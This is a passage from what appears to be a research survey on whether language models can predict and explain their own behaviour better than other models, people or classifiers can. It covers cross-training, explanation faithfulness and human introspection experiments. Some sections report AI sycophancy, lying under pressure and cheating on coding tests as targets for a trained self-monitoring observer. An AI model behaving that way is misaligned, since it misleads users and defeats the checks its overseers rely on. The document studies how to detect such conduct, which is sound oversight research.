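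A fairer comparison is between single answers. Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's item-informed answers against every model's behaviour. The answers scored +0.27 against the answering model's own behaviour and +0.25 against other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of +0.02. (The +0.27 is probably higher than the +0.24 above because this analysis skips constant predictions instead of scoring them as 0.) Answers about AI agents in general showed a similar advantage, so projection could explain this small gap.

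Larger models did no better. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare models of different sizes, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave answers that matched their own behaviour about as well as they matched the smaller models'. The difference was −0.01 with reasoning off and +0.03 with a little reasoning.

When the models saw only a description, the average of the other models' self-reports scored +0.10 and the target model's own scored +0.04, both almost useless for predicting its behaviour. On DiscrimEval, the smaller models' self-reports correlated with each other at +0.74 on average, but with the reporting model's own behaviour at only +0.35. Noise in the measured behaviour lowers the second figure somewhat, but reports this similar cannot contain much information about how the models differ.

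### Give several readers the same record

A model might be unable to predict its own behaviour without a record of it, but still find a pattern in that record that another model would miss. The grid of behavioural records tested this by comparing models with their peers. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model with a fixed analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, which was given the same record and the identity of the model it described.

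The analyst's predictions correlated with behaviour at +0.28 and the models' own at +0.19. The paired difference was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). More than half of this difference comes from MASK, the test of lying under pressure, where the analyst's correlation was +0.66 and the models' was +0.21 across only nine conditions. On airline policy, the models' predictions were more accurate than the analyst's, with correlations of +0.15 and −0.12 respectively.

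Claude Sonnet 4 may also extrapolate from a list of numbers better than a small model like GPT-5.4-nano. The grid of peers controls for this difference, and in that grid the readers had no advantage on their own records.

The researchers also measured how much reading the record improved each reader's predictions over those made from a description alone. The correlation rose by 0.13 for models reading their own record, by 0.08 for the analyst and by 0.24 for models reading each other's. So the analyst's lead comes partly from a better starting guess. The 0.13 figure is probably too high, because the researchers could calculate it only where the original self-report varied between conditions.

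There is no sign that a model is better than other models at predicting its own behaviour from a behavioural record, so a developer who has such a record can use whichever model predicts most accurately from it.

### The similarity problem

Suppose Llama predicts its own answers better than Qwen predicts them, with equal evidence and equal ability. Llama might have privileged access, but Qwen might also do worse simply because it is a different sort of model. The same training shapes both Llama's answers and its predictions about which questions are tricky, so its predictions will fit its own behavior. A near-copy of Llama would therefore also predict Llama well, and Llama would predict the near-copy well, though neither has access to the other's internal states.

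Before any fine-tuning, Binder and colleagues tested whether each model's self-predictions matched its own behaviour better than another model's. Most models showed no notable difference, but the predictions of Llama 70B and GPT-4o matched their own behaviour better. This could be evidence of self-knowledge, or the comparison model may just have behaved differently from these two.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has privileged access when its advantage comes from resembling the model it predicts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but denies that the result demonstrates a mechanism in which a model is explicitly aware of its own processing. On a stricter view, an ability that a near-copy shares is not privileged. The stricter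 view is more useful here because the new version of a model doesn't need to report on itself if last month's version can predict it as well as the new version predicts itself.

### Near-identical models as observers

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) included observer models nearly identical to the target, to separate self-knowledge from resemblance between models. It tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, some of which were versions of the same OLMo model trained on the same data in a different order.

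They studied language because it lets researchers measure a model's preferences without asking about them. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words. To find out whether it prefers "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" to the same sentence with "is", researchers can compare the two probabilities:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then measured each model's prompted preference by asking it which sentence was better and comparing the log probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they correlated A's prompted preferences with B's direct preferences. They measured the similarity of two models as the correlation between their direct preferences. To count as introspection, a model's prompted answers had to fit its own probabilities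 better than this similarity would predict.

The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, most of them differing in a single point of grammar. The main analysis kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a self-advantage can't show up when nearly all the models agree. The models judged grammar well, but on these pairs the correlation between a model's prompted preferences and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Prompted preferences correlated with the model's own probabilities only 0.03 more than with those of unrelated models, and not statistically significantly more than with those of models in the same family.

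In the second experiment, the models chose between two possible next words for 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random items have no right answer, so shared knowledge of English does less to make the models agree. Song, Mahowald and Hu again found no same-model advantage beyond what similarity between models would explain.

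The OLMo models give the closest comparison. The table shows how well each model's prompted preferences fitted the probabilities of other OLMo models, and how much better they fitted its own probabilities.

| Test items | Correlation with other OLMo models | Extra correlation with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
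| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. But the control for similarity may also remove the effect of real introspection. If Llama's prompted answers reproduced its own probabilities perfectly, and those probabilities correlated with Qwen's at 0.8, the answers would correlate at 1 with Llama's probabilities and at 0.8 with Qwen's, exactly as similarity predicts. The analysis would find no extra advantage for Llama, even though Llama had perfect access to its own preferences. For the same reason, an OLMo model that could read its own probabilities would predict a near-identical OLMo model almost as well as itself.

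The low correlations are stronger evidence than the lack of an advantage. A model that could read its own probabilities should score far above 0.25 when asked about them, and its answers should fit an unrelated model only as far as the two models' probabilities agree. On the disputed pairs, the answers fitted unrelated models about 0.05 better than expected from how fit varied with model similarity, which suggests that the answers draw on general knowledge of English.

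Even this evidence has a weakness, because only three of the eight prompt wordings in the grammar experiment asked what "you" would produce. The other five asked which sentence was grammatical, acceptable or better English. A model with access to its own probabilities would not need to use them to answer a question about English. A better test would take two similar models, select the items on which their probabilities disagree, ask each model what it would write, and check whether its answers match its own probabilities or the other model's.

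### The temperature study

The temperature study by Song and colleagues compares three ways of judging whether a sentence came from a model with a high or a low temperature setting:

| Method | Who judges | What the judge has |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The model that wrote the sentence, in the same reply | The instruction and the sentence |
| Same-model prediction | The same model, in a new conversation | The instruction and the sentence |
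| Cross-model prediction | A different model | The instruction and the sentence |

If same-model prediction beats cross-model prediction, the model may recognise when a sentence is unusual by its own standards. If self-reflection beats same-model prediction, information from writing the sentence must have helped.

They used only sentences written at temperatures of 0 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 2. Accuracy was no better than guessing, and neither advantage appeared.

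The comparison gives the observers and the self-reflecting model closely matched evidence, but it is slightly unfair to self-reflection. The observers judged at a temperature of 0, while the self-reflecting model wrote its judgment at the temperature being tested. At a temperature of 2, its word choice is erratic.

Temperature is also unusually hard for a model to introspect on. It changes how the software picks a word after the network has computed the probabilities, so the network can detect it only through the words already picked, which the observer also sees. Failure to report temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report tendencies that training has built into the network, such as giving way to an insistent user.

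### Explanations from the model and from outsiders

The best evidence for a self-advantage without special training comes from a study of models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its decision in a similar case. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. The predictor guesses once with the explanation and once without it.

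The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, explanations from each of the 18 models improved predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%.

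A plausible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had made the same decision about the first case. The predictors came from neither family.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's | Uplift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
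| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The uplift is consistent but small. Predictors were right a little over 70% of the time without an explanation, so an uplift of 1.7 to 4.3 points means roughly one extra correct prediction per 100. Outsiders' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

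General ability does not explain the uplift, because models' own explanations were more useful even when the outsider was the stronger model. Private reasoning doesn't seem to explain it either, because the Gemma models had an advantage even though they do not reason before they answer. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had an advantage of 3.4 points, and GPT-5.2 had one of 8.9 points, with a wide interval of 4.5 to 13.2.

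The outsiders did not have equal evidence, though. Each explained its own decision, which happened to match the target's, and had seen none of the target's other decisions. In effect, Mayne and colleagues scored one model's self-explanation against another model's behaviour, much as Blandfort and Pawar did with self-reports. Their conclusion that explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior" is therefore too strong. An outsider with 50 of the target's past decisions might have inferred what influences the target's choices and written a better explanation.

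Similarity could also explain the uplift, since every outsider came from a different family. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had joined recently, while Claude cited several factors, including her low salary and junior position. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors got the target's decision right when given its own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

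Privileged access would produce this result, but so would resemblance. GPT-5.2 could process the profile again, pick out the short service as seemingly important, and cite it. A near-copy of GPT-5.2 would pick out the same fact and write an equally useful explanation. Requiring the outsider to make the same decision does little to rule out this explanation, because models that weigh the facts quite differently will often agree when there are only two options.

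Mayne and colleagues could test this by swapping explanations between near-identical models, such as the OLMo variants. They could also check whether the uplift shrinks as the outsider agrees with the target on more of the other cases. Until someone runs such tests, their results are good evidence that a model's explanation is more informative than one from a model in a different family, but weak evidence of introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a contrary result, in which a second model trained on the target's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the target did after the same training.

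### The same model before training

An earlier version of the target is also a useful observer. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices according to random hidden weights, and asked both the trained models and the original models about those weights. The two versions differ only in the fine-tuning, so general resemblance cannot explain a large gap in their accuracy.

| Model | Trained model's report (95% interval) | Original model's report (95% interval) |
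|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |

The figures are correlations with the weights that the trained model used. The original GPT-4o predicted these weights slightly better than chance, perhaps because the training had not completely replaced its ordinary preferences. For example, a model that gave weight to high ceilings before training may still give them a little weight after it is trained to choose as Macbeth would.

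This check addresses common sense as an explanation, but it breaks the rule of equal evidence because the original models had never seen any of the training choices. Anyone who had seen them could estimate Macbeth's weights from the condos he picked, just as the researchers estimated the trained model's weights from its choices. The original models' failure therefore doesn't show whether an outsider that had learned from the same choices could report the weights as accurately as the trained model.

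## Train a second model to predict the first

A fair comparison with the GPT-4o that learned Macbeth's choices requires a second model trained on the same choices. This second model, called a cross-trained observer, is fine-tuned on records of the first model's behaviour, so both models learn from the same examples before either makes a prediction. Binder and colleagues developed the standard version in October 2024, and most researchers who have since tested privileged access have either copied it or disputed it.

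### How the procedure works

Binder and colleagues define a model as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. Because outside researchers cannot obtain all of a commercial model's training data, Binder and colleagues gave the second model examples of the first model's behaviour and assumed that these would be about as useful.

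With Llama 70B as the target and GPT-4o as the observer, the procedure is:

1. Llama answers ordinary prompts, such as continuing a list of animals or a sentence from Wikipedia, giving its most likely answer each time.
2. The researchers compute a simple property of each answer, such as its second character, whether a number is even, or whether the chosen option is the more wealth-seeking one.
3. They fine-tune Llama on 30,000 questions that begin "Suppose you were asked the following", each paired with the correct property.
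4. They collect fresh answers from the fine-tuned Llama.
5. They fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions, using the fine-tuned Llama's behaviour as the correct answers.
6. Both models predict the fine-tuned Llama's behaviour on datasets that neither saw in training.

The questions ask for a property of the output because a model asked for the whole output could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the prompt. Neither model may write out its reasoning before it predicts. Six datasets are used for training and six others for testing, but the properties stay the same. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia continuations and then be asked the same question about lists of animals.

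Steps 4 and 5 are included because training Llama to predict itself slightly changes its behaviour. If GPT-4o had trained on the original Llama's behaviour, it would have learned about a different model from the one being tested. Binder and colleagues note that their choice slightly favours the observer, GPT-4o, because it trains on exactly the behaviour it will have to predict, while Llama trains on its own behaviour from before the change.

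### The 17-point gap

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time, a gap of about 17 points. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. The average self-advantage is about 15 points. A difference in general ability cannot explain it, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. GPT-4 also had an advantage, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 points.

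Training also made Llama better at estimating how likely its possible answers were, even though the training answers recorded only its most likely output. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would give "a" a probability of 70%. On this kind of question, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 points before training to 8.7 after it, while the cross-trained observer's error was 21.3. Llama could not have learned these probabilities from the examples, so it probably ran the prompt through itself. Llama improved less on other properties.

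The advantage disappeared on the behaviour that matters most for safety, which was whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" or gave a hint. After Binder and colleagues trained both models to predict this, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against 50% for always guessing the most common outcome. Both had learned something about when Llama changes its answer, but Llama had no special insight into it. The models also failed on properties of long outputs, such as stories. Self-simulation would explain this, since a model can't simulate a whole story before producing the first word of its prediction.

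### What the training rules out

Without cross-training, GPT-4o might predict Llama badly just because it does not know Llama's habits, such as a preference for even numbers or for the first option in a list. Cross-training shows GPT-4o these habits in thousands of examples of Llama's behavior, so they no longer give Llama an advantage in predicting itself. Llama's reputation doesn't give it an advantage either, because the examples are a much better source of information about Llama than anything people have written.

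But no set of examples can cover all of a model's behavior. GPT-4o can learn that Llama tends to choose even numbers, but it can hardly learn how Llama would finish every sentence in Wikipedia. Binder and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o needed more data, and found that its accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. A somewhat larger sample would probably not have closed the gap, but a different observer model or fine-tuning method might have done better. An observer with unlimited records of Llama's behavior would become a copy of Llama, and Llama's advantage would vanish even if it had perfect access to its own states. A self-advantage found through cross-training is therefore relative to a particular observer and amount of data.

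The two models also differ before the experiment begins, and Llama might already have memorised facts about itself. Binder and colleagues argue against this, noting that the models predicted themselves poorly before training. That is reasonable evidence, though a model could have memorised the facts without being able to use them in an answer.

A less obvious handicap is that the training questions address the observer as "you", although the correct answers describe Llama. GPT-4o therefore has to learn to answer questions about "you" as if they were about Llama. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to be enough, and their early experiments supported that expectation. Naming Llama in the question would still be a cleaner design.

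Cross-training does not remove the similarity problem. A near-copy of Llama, fine-tuned on the same record of Llama's behavior, might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself. The experiment did not test this because it included no near-copies.

Singh and colleagues object instead to how the gap is interpreted. They hold that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents its own processing instead of merely carrying it out. To predict the second character of its answer, Llama only has to work out the answer and pick out a letter. On this view, the 17-point gap is real and may reflect privileged access, but it is not evidence of introspection. For a developer who wants accurate self-reports, the distinction matters mainly because self-simulation can only reveal what the model would do with a prompt it has been given.

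Binder and colleagues also tested whether the trained model was repeating a memorised description of itself. If it was, changing its behaviour would leave its predictions closer to the old behaviour than to the new. They took GPT-4o after its self-prediction training and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where this changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

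### Explaining internal features

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) extended cross-training from a model's outputs to its internal workings. In the main experiment, the researchers trained several explainer models to describe features of a target model, Llama-3.1-8B. Features are directions in a model's internal states that become active on certain inputs. For instance, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" should get a description like "city names".

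The explainers then described features they had not seen. They also described whole internal states, which were unlike anything in their training. For features, a judge model rated how similar each description was to a reference description. For whole states, the score was the correlation between the activity predicted from the description and the actual activity. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

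| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with an aligned adapter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

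Li and colleagues present this as evidence of privileged access, since the target explains itself better than larger or unrelated models do. But the previous version of Llama explains the target just as well, and the chat version does nearly as well. The advantage depends on how similar the explainer is to the target, so it is not privileged access in the strict sense, which counts even a near-copy as an outsider.

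Some of the gap also comes from translating between models. The explainer receives the feature as a list of numbers taken from Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen and the 70B model need an adapter to convert those numbers into a form they can use. Aligning the adapter with the 70B model's own internal states before training raised that model's score on whole states from 12.6 to 33.8. It still did worse than copying the nearest description, which requires no understanding, so these observers were too weak to show what a capable outside model could do.

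In another task, which doesn't use the adapter, a model answers an exam question that contains a hint, and the explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. Li and colleagues again found that models explained themselves best. In all their experiments the target is the original model, which stays fixed, so a "self-explaining" Llama is a fine-tuned copy describing the Llama from before fine-tuning.

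### The same two models, with no advantage

*Would this change your answer?* tested a broader version of the hint question on the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found no self-advantage. Its questions come from a pipeline that searches real conversations for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

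The researchers turned each such experiment into a yes/no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved the rate by at most 15, and they dropped the cases in between. For each target, they trained both models on the same 23,944 questions about that target, with the same settings. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per target, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

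The paper offers two explanations for the conflict with Li and colleagues. Privileged access may be a fragile effect, or a wider range of questions may need more training data, because a model has to learn the target's general habits before it can learn to use private information.

A third explanation seems at least as likely. Any good reader of the conversations could probably answer many of the questions, which leaves little room for self-knowledge to help. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no training on either target. Running the comparison only on edits that affect Qwen and Llama differently would be a stronger test.

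*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* found mixed results. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct predictions, to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer. They scored the trained models on each other's behaviour as well as their own. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, but Qwen and GPT-OSS each did better on their own behaviour. The paper concludes that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself. The training sets were small (between 1,088 and 1,275 examples per task for Llama), so the models may have learned more about how to approach such questions than about any particular target.

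### A large advantage with weak observers

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest recent advantage. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The observer is the same network as the assistant, so it can use everything the assistant computed. They trained it partly on questions about hidden instructions. For example, they privately told the assistant to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the assistant's style from the conversation.

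They then tested whether the observer could detect misbehaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tests. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random case of misbehaviour than to a random innocent case, so guessing scores 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

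The paper takes this gap of more than 0.22 as evidence of privileged access. But another outside model, with no training on Qwen, read the same transcripts and averaged 0.828. The cross-trained models therefore did much worse than an outsider can, and most of the gap reflects their weakness. The difference between 0.907 and 0.828 is more informative, and it is still substantial. It is largest on sycophancy and on a test of whether irrelevant information about values shifts a model's numerical estimates. In both, the transcript may show little of what influenced the answer, so private information could plausibly help. But the model that averaged 0.828 lacked the observer's training, which could also explain some of this difference.

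In some of the multiple-choice training questions about the assistant's next response, the wrong options came from other models' responses to the same prompt. This is worth copying because knowing what a typical assistant would say is not enough to find the right option.

### What separates the positive results from the null ones

The choice of models cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues and *Would this change your answer?* reached opposite results with the same pair. The length of the predicted behaviour explains more. Binder and colleagues found their advantage on outputs of a few words at most, and Li and colleagues' hint task also has a short answer. The prompts in *Would this change your answer?* usually lead to long responses. A model can compute a short answer internally and report a property of it, but it cannot do this for a page of text.

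Self-simulation does not explain every result, though. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", even though the prediction is a simple yes or no. Perhaps this prediction takes two simulations, one of the first answer and one of the reply to the challenge. Or perhaps all models change their answers on the same hard questions, and a second model can identify those just as easily.

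The positive results also tend to come from studies in which the models differ a lot or the observer is weak. Choosing models that behave differently, as Binder and colleagues did, is good design because it makes self-knowledge easier to detect. A weak observer can produce the same pattern even if the target has no self-knowledge. Scoring an untrained outside model is a simple way to check for this problem. If cross-training leaves the observer less accurate than an ordinary model reading the same text, its failure is not evidence that the target has private knowledge.

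### Predicting one's own correctness

Many more researchers have studied whether a model can predict if its own answers are correct. Binder and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues that included a cross-prediction test on models about as capable as GPT-3 and found mixed but generally positive results.

*Generalized Correctness Models* is the closest recent counterpart to cross-training. It found that Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were about equally good at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly when neither could see the answers, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. But Llama gets 78.3% of the exam questions right, so always predicting that Llama would be right would score about the same. On this measure, neither model had learned enough for the tie to be more than weak evidence that Llama has no advantage in predicting itself.

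A stronger result from the same paper is that other models' records help predict a model's correctness. The researchers trained the small Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, and it predicted each of them better than a copy trained on that model's record alone, by 2.2 points of accuracy on average. The version trained on all eight also beat Llama3-70B's own confidence estimates by 2.4 points. Most of what a predictor can learn about correctness seems to be common to many models, which fits how little exam performance varies between them.

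*Masked by Consensus* found that some information about the target remains private. Classifiers that read the target's own internal states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so an outsider's own chance of success is usually a good guide to the target's. The advantage on factual questions grew in deeper layers, which would be expected if those layers contained the result of searching the model's memory. There was no advantage in mathematics, even on questions where the models disagreed.

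This test exaggerates the practical value of private information because it uses questions chosen so that exactly one model succeeds, which makes the outsider's expectation about itself always the wrong guide to the target. Still, if the target's states held nothing private, the two kinds of classifier should have done equally well on these questions. The result on factual questions is therefore good evidence that the private information exists, but not that a model uses it when asked how likely it is to be right.

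### Predicting one response and knowing a tendency

Even if a model clearly beat a cross-trained observer, the result would only cover predictions of single responses. Developers usually want to know how often a model will do something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' self-prediction training on Llama-3.3-70B and found that the training barely improved the model's knowledge of such tendencies. Results were similar for three other models.

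| Model | Accuracy on its next response | Always guessing the commonest answer | Correlation of self-reports with behaviour | Correlation of item-informed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
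| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

The correlations come from the tuning conditions and only some of the evaluations, so they are not comparable with the main results. Each model trained only on its own record, and no other model trained on that record, so the table does not show how much of the improvement in accuracy required privileged access.

The last column is the most surprising, because item-informed prediction starts with single items, so a model that has learned to predict its next response should have improved. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the model has difficulty allowing for random variation between responses. A simpler possibility is that the skill did not transfer, because the training questions were about things like the second word of a response and the test questions were about giving in to a user. Binder and colleagues also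 found no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar propose having the model write its answer to the item first and then turn that answer into a prediction. If this helped, it would show that the model could already simulate itself but was not doing so unprompted.

They also trained models directly on rates. Each model saw several example questions and had to state how many times out of 100 it would answer yes to similar questions. The test used the gap described earlier, how much more often a model agrees when agreeing means answering "yes". All four models got better at predicting their own gaps on new categories of question. Llama's correlation rose from +0.46 to +0.93 and DeepSeek's from −0.17 to +0.72. So models can learn to describe a tendency, but the training didn't consistently improve self-reports on sycophancy or exam knowledge. Gemma's correlation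 on sycophancy fell from −0.11 to −0.34.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training at one level, either single responses or rates, improves answers only at that level and mostly for the kinds of question in the training data. They offer this as a hypothesis because it rests on only nine evaluations.

### Training moves the behaviour being predicted

Fine-tuning a model to describe itself also changes how it behaves, so its training data goes out of date as it learns. On average, training on rates moved Llama's yes/no gaps by 27 percentage points, Qwen2.5-72B's by 12, Gemma's by 5 and DeepSeek's by 4. To find out whether a model describes itself accurately, researchers have to measure its behaviour again after training.

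Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes its old behaviour, but their figures fit that description better for Qwen. Qwen's predictions correlated at +0.85 with its new behaviour and +0.95 with its old behaviour. For Llama, the correlations were +0.93 with the new behaviour and +0.74 with the old, so its predictions seem to have changed along with its behaviour.

Training can also make a model's behaviour more typical, and typical behaviour is easier for anyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar correct for this with the cross-model mean, which involves no self-report:

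self-specific gain = rise in the self-report's correlation − rise in the cross-model mean's correlation

On DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training on rates. The cross-model mean's correlation rose by 0.12, so Gemma's gain over that baseline was 0.29. The gain was positive for all four models, but the researchers' noise filter excludes the DiscrimEval measurements for Llama and Qwen as too unreliable, so the evidence comes mainly from Gemma and DeepSeek. After training on single responses, Llama's gain was about zero.

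The correction is cautious in one way and lenient in two. If self-reports track behaviour only through the pattern that models share, then:

correlation of self-report with behaviour = (its correlation with the mean) × (the mean's correlation with behaviour)

The first factor cannot exceed 1, so a rise of 0.12 in the second can add at most 0.12, and subtracting all of it is cautious. But when behaviour becomes less typical, the correction increases the estimated gain. DeepSeek's self-reports improved by 0.04 while the cross-model mean got worse by 0.095, so its corrected gain is 0.135. The correction also does not account for the possibility that the self-reports became more typical, which would raise the first factor and improve accuracy without any self-knowledge.

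Training only on differences from the typical model gives more convincing evidence on this point. It produced a gain of 0.40 for Gemma, but −0.04 for DeepSeek. Training a second model on Gemma's record would show whether a model other than Gemma could make the same gain.

Researchers can also try to keep the model's behaviour from changing during training. *Would this change your answer?* added a penalty for deviating from the original model's responses, which kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions. *Introspective Oversight* trained the assistant to keep matching its original responses for the same reason.

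Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that such a penalty can preserve old behaviour and also help a model's explanations fit its new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain whether a hint, a change of viewpoint or a user's stated role affected its answers, and the training targets always described the original model. The trained model's behaviour drifted a little despite the penalty. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for viewpoint and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

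This is some of the best evidence that a model's answers about itself can depend on its own current processing. The trained model described itself rather than the original model, even though the original is a near-copy of it and supplied all the training labels. When the researchers altered internal states at various points in the network, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. However, self-simulation would produce all of these results, and the behaviours were again choices between a few options.

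Guo and colleagues report that a model can learn to explain itself even when its training explanations describe a similar model from another family. This is a problem for cross-training, because an observer trained on records of Llama's behaviour might learn to predict its own behaviour instead and so score badly on Llama. Researchers can check for this by scoring the observer's predictions against both its own behaviour and Llama's.

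## Use people and simple classifiers as observers

By the 1970s, psychologists were comparing self-reports with observers' predictions to find out whether people introspect when they explain a choice or repeat what most people believe about such choices. Recitation in language models is a similar problem.

### The job applicant experiment

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. Then they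 said how much each factor had influenced each rating.

The researchers measured a factor's actual effect by comparing the average ratings of readers who had been exposed to it with those of readers who had not. They also asked observers, who never saw the file, questions such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
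|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

For intelligence, the observers' guesses were as accurate as the readers' reports and correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Both groups did badly on the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common theories, such as the idea that good grades make a person seem intelligent. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers given a general description of the situation.

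They also suggested a control for studies in which stockbrokers or clinicians report how they weigh information. Researchers would ask a stockbroker how the average stockbroker, or a particular colleague, weighs information. They would then check how much better they can predict the stockbroker's real choices when they add the self-report to those answers. Asking about the average stockbroker is the human version of the generic-AI question, and asking about a colleague is the human version of the named-model question.

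### What a match leaves open

Readers could have introspected accurately about intelligence even if observers reached the same answers from common beliefs. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes White (1987), who wrote that "one cannot assume a straightforward relationship" between introspective access and accuracy.

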